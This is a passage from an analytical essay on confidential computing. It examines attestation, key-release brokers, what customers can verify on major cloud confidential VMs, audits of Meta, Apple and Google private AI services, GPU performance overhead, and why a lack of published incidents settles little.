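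A buyer's reason for adopting confidential computing doesn't show how well it protects them. Many buyers want protection from outside attackers, but a TEE can't stop attackers who exploit a flaw in the application. A bank that buys the technology only to satisfy a regulator is still well protected against a rogue administrator if its key broker refuses keys to machines that fail attestation. Motive may still matter indirectly, because a bank that only wants a report has less reason to keep its key-release policy strict.

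Earlier sponsored research has similar limits. Arm's *Confidential Computing*, based on a survey of 250 executives in the winter of 2020–21, reports in its headline that 91% of enterprises say the technology improves innovation. This figure measures expectations, in which Arm, a chip designer, had a commercial interest.

### Checking is the hard part

In IDC's survey, 84.5% of respondents named validating attestation's chains of trust as a main challenge or risk in adopting confidential computing, more than chose any other answer. About 78% said the technology was niche with limited proof points, 75% cited a lack of skilled staff, and 68% cited inconsistent approaches among cloud providers, which lock customers in. Lack of standardisation came next, at 62%.

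These answers support the case for common formats, but verification requires more than a format. CENSUS lists six layers that a verifier has to handle, including judging the patch level of hardware and firmware and maintaining a list of approved software. Somebody has to do both again after every update. CENSUS is a consultancy that can expect to be paid for such work, but its own difficulties on Google Cloud in 2025 make the point credible.

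Only 14% of respondents named enforcing policy controls as a challenge. Most of them probably hadn't reached that stage, since fewer than one in five had anything in production, but the low figure could also mean that enforcement is easy once the check works.

### What the large clouds let customers check

*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister et al., 2025), presented at the ACSAC security conference, examined five confidential virtual machine (CVM) services from Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. It judged them by the standard that a customer should have to trust the chip maker but not the cloud company. All five services failed to meet that standard in at least one place.

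| Service | What the customer can check | Where the customer must trust the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Azure CVM, AMD | A hardware report saved when the machine started | Closed-source firmware, and a closed-source layer between the CVM and the chip |
| Azure confidential containers, AMD | A fresh report with a fingerprint of the customer's policy | The closed-source system that enforces the policy |
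| AWS CVM, AMD | A fresh report on firmware that the customer can rebuild from source | The operating system, which an AWS tool modifies before launch |
| Google CVM, AMD | A fresh report | Closed-source firmware, and an operating system that the report doesn't cover |
| Google CVM, Intel | A fresh report that also covers the operating system | The closed-source firmware that measures the operating system |

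AWS did best on firmware, but its hardware report covered nothing else. Altering the operating system wouldn't change the fingerprint in that report, so a hospital that checked it carefully could still give its key to tampered software. Google's Intel service measured much more of the machine, but it relied on firmware that the customer couldn't inspect.

Despite these shortcomings, the services can still make a rogue employee less likely to succeed, though the hospital must still trust the company as a whole. On an ordinary server, an administrator can simply copy the memory. On these CVMs, the administrator would have to tamper with firmware or system images that the provider controls, which is harder to do alone and easier for colleagues to notice. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the shortcomings make the services, strictly speaking, "superfluous". *A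 Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2026), the conference version, has a slightly milder abstract than the preprint, with "major cloud providers" instead of "all major cloud providers".

The study covers only CPUs and dates from early 2025. At that time, Microsoft was developing an open-source version of its hidden layer but had not yet put it into these services, so some entries in the table may be out of date.

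The researchers also suggest why providers haven't faced more pressure. When several companies pool data, for example to develop a drug, each may worry mainly about the others and treat the cloud company as neutral. Closed firmware matters less to them than to the hospital. It would matter a lot under the rules of gematik, a German health-technology body that requires some systems, including electronic patient records, to exclude the infrastructure provider by technical means.

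### Who runs the verifier

Even when a customer can obtain good evidence, someone still has to judge it. In practice that can be the cloud company, a chip maker or the customer.

| Verifier | What it checks | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | CPU evidence from Azure | Microsoft |
| Intel Trust Authority | CPU evidence itself; GPU evidence through NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
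| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | GPU evidence | NVIDIA |
| The customer's own, such as Trustee | Both, depending on the configuration | The chip makers and its own staff |

Microsoft runs its verifier inside an Intel SGX enclave, so customers can check that a genuine enclave is responding. But Eisoldt and colleagues found that, because the verifier's code is closed, customers could only compare the code's fingerprint with a value from Microsoft. A hospital that distrusts Microsoft gains little from that comparison. The service is optional, and another verifier can read the same saved report.

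Intel's verifier is more independent of the cloud company. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Confidential Space, Google's service for running sensitive workloads, describes how Google integrated Intel's verifier with the service. With this setup, Google runs the machine and Intel checks the CPU, but Google's firmware still isn't open to inspection.

For jobs on several GPUs, Intel passes on a single true-or-false result from NVIDIA, along with details for each of up to eight chips. Intel describes the single result as the main field for a policy to check. It also strongly recommends that production customers supply an access key for NVIDIA's service. Without a key, NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability and may limit requests. A hospital that repeated its checks every minute without a key could therefore find that some didn't complete, even though its machines were sound.

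Running its own verifier gives the hospital the most independence but also takes the most work. Staff have to update the expected values whenever the software changes. A hospital that can't hire those staff may be safer using Intel's service than relying on a poorly maintained verifier of its own.

### Withholding a key and logging a failure

Confidential AI, which sells confidential-computing services, has built a system that controls the release of decryption keys. Its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a developer that licenses an expensive model to a customer, who runs it on their own infrastructure. The customer receives the encrypted weights, and a broker releases the key only to a program that proves it is running in a TEE and is the exact version the developer approved.

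Meeting the second condition took extra engineering. The system uses Kubernetes, which distributes packaged programs across many machines. An ordinary attestation report covers what a machine loaded at launch, so two programs that start on it later have the same report. If the broker had checked only the machine, any program there could have requested another program's key. Confidential AI therefore added an identity for each program. A program with different code or settings gets the encrypted weights but not the key.

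Google Cloud's integrity monitoring for CVMs comes closest to the opposite approach. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, it reports start-up measurement results through Google's own monitoring tool rather than in the attestation report. If the hospital relied on this feature alone, a failed measurement would produce an alert, and an administrator could finish copying the records before anyone read the alert. Customers can separately turn on secure boot, which blocks unsigned start-up software.

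A deployment can appear to provide real security while providing only compliance assurance. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a form for recording how an organisation set up a confidential GPU server with customer-controlled keys, and it has a field for "Positive/negative tests". The completed example lists four positive results and no negative ones: the CVM boots, attestation succeeds, the broker releases a test key, and the model answers requests. A broker that gave its key to everybody would therefore pass all four tests.

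The hospital could run the missing test with little effort. It could put the GPU in ordinary mode, request the key and confirm that the broker does not release it, then repeat the test with altered software and with an outdated driver.

### What outsiders can check in private AI services

Meta, Apple and Google all run AI services that promise to keep users' data from the company itself. The relying party in these services is usually a phone, and its owner will never read an attestation report, so users depend heavily on outside experts to check the promise.

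Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the programs behind WhatsApp's Private Processing, but keeps its models and system prompts private. Cloudflare keeps a log of approved software versions, and a user's phone rejects software that isn't in it. Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that lets outsiders detect deleted or altered entries. Meta acknowledges that Cloudflare's log is simpler, so researchers have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Trail of Bits adds that outsiders still can't fully reproduce the confidential virtual machine images from source.

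Meta also commissioned two audits and published them. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records 12 weeks of work and rates eight of its 28 findings as high severity. Two of them show how a compromised machine could have passed attestation:

- The system loaded some settings after it had taken the fingerprint of its software. A malicious insider could have used them to load code that copied every message, and the report would still have been valid.
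- The phone accepted the patch level that the AMD firmware reported about itself, without comparing it with AMD's signed certificate. Old firmware with a known flaw could have passed itself off as new.

Meta fixed both before launch. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partly resolved four, and left eight of low or informational severity unresolved, with a written justification for each. Trail of Bits thinks that tests with faulty components and malicious inputs would have caught many of the 28, which is a good reason to add the refusal tests that NVIDIA's example lacks. Trail of Bits didn't find the relay weakness that formal analysis later revealed.

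Apple gives outsiders more ways to inspect its system. Before an iPhone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, it checks a public log to confirm that the server runs software Apple has published. According to SecurityWeek, Apple also released source code for key components and a virtual environment in which researchers can run the server software on a Mac. The Stack reported that Apple offers bounties of up to $1 million.

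Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that one of the security company's researchers found using the virtual environment. The flaw was in the code that sets up a server as it starts, and an attacker could have used it to undermine the service's privacy guarantees. Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. Apple separately commissions a SOC 3 audit of its controls over the system that provisions these servers. Auditors examine whether those controls operated effectively over a period, which is useful to customers who need documentation. But this differs from searching the code for mistakes, and a customer with only the audit report would have had little chance of learning about this flaw.

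In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* described two protections against stolen keys as the service expands to Google Cloud, which uses Intel processors. Attestation requires at least two roots of trust from independent companies wherever a compromised component could leak user data. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. Either measure should stop an attacker who has stolen an Intel key from a server at home, because the key is insufficient by itself and the server isn't in the ledger. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during the summer preview. The hospital also can't easily copy an arrangement that took three very large companies to build.

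Google's own service, Private AI Compute, has also had an external review. NCC Group (2025) reports reasonable coverage of all components in scope, with limitations for several, including attestation between the front end and the servers that run the models. It found that a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users creates noise, according to The Hacker News (2025).

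The service has changed since that review. In September 2026, Google added memory that persists between requests, according to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). Stored memories are a more attractive target than requests that disappear after a few seconds, so the 2025 review is weaker evidence about the current service. The hardware is also changing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first confidential TPU runs alongside AMD's Turin processors.

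### Does the cost explain low use?

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential mode slows down AI work. They ran each job twice on a machine with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs, once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on and once with both off. Both researchers work for Confidential AI, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

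| Work on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard SGLang software | 34–39% less output |
| One GPU, patched software | Usually about 1% less, at worst 6.5% |
| Four or eight GPUs, long answers | 1.5–3% less |
| Eight GPUs, short answers | 14% less |
| Training on eight GPUs | 11–13% more time, or 24% in one low-precision format |

The GPU calculates almost as fast as before. The delay comes from communication, because every instruction from the CVM travels over an encrypted channel. Sending one takes 15.7 microseconds, up from 3.45. In a test with vLLM, another program for running language models, each step of generating text needed about 185 instructions:

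$$185\times(15.7-3.45)\ \mu\text{s}\approx 2.3\ \text{ms}$$

A step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection, so the extra 2.3 milliseconds cut output by about a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling many instructions into one. It can also copy finished words back to the CVM while the GPU works on the next ones, which standard SGLang failed to do in confidential mode. Encrypting the links between GPUs adds further overhead to jobs that use several of them, and software can't remove it.

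The low figures are achievable, but Asad and Grunseid note that the main fix isn't yet standard in the software people install. An organisation that turned on confidential mode without the fix might well lose a third of its output and abandon the trial.

Suppose the hospital's GPU server costs €100,000 a year, another invented figure. If it lost 3% of its output, the hospital would need to buy about €3,100 of extra capacity to do the same work. At a 35% loss, it would need about €54,000. Both amounts are well below the €151,000 that the hospital gained in the earlier example, but €54,000 is far more than the €11,000 it gained with a broker that never refused a key.

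Performance therefore looks like a poor explanation for low use. Only 21% of IDC's respondents named it as a challenge, a quarter of the share who named attestation, although respondents who weren't thinking of GPUs may not have known about the worst cases. The benchmark also leaves out the time needed to run attestation and start a CVM, and the salaries of the people who maintain reference values and investigate failed checks. Those salaries may well cost a hospital more than the lost output.

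### Why a quiet incident record settles little

The flaws described above came from audits and research environments, not breaches, so they don't show how often confidential computing has stopped or failed to stop a real thief.

A lack of published breaches wouldn't show whether these systems are secure either, because both failed and successful attacks can go unreported. An administrator who looks in memory, finds encrypted data and gives up has no reason to tell anyone. If the administrator uses a stolen key instead, the attestation report is still valid, and the hospital may never learn of the theft.

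The small number of deployments makes the absence of published incidents even less informative. Suppose 100 hospitals like the one in the example each have a 2% yearly chance of an attack by an administrator, and one successful attack in 20 becomes public. If the technology is useless and 90% of attacks succeed, the chance of a year with no published incident is about 91%. If it works as assumed and 20% succeed, the chance is about 98%. Ten years without a published incident would be more informative, since the chances would be 41% and 82%, but the hardware would have changed several times by then.

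Better reporting could shorten the wait. When an organisation discloses a breach, it could state whether confidential mode was on, whether the broker was enforcing its policy, and whether the attacker defeated the TEE, used a stolen key or came in through the application. Broker operators could publish how many key requests they refused each year and why, separating tampering from outdated drivers and faulty memory.

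Much of the necessary data probably exists already. The example in NVIDIA's template sends the broker's logs, without the contents of any request, to a security-monitoring system, so an operator could count refusals without exposing patient records. Operators would also need to publish the results of tests meant to trigger refusals, because a year with no refusals could mean either that every machine was sound or that the broker had stopped checking.
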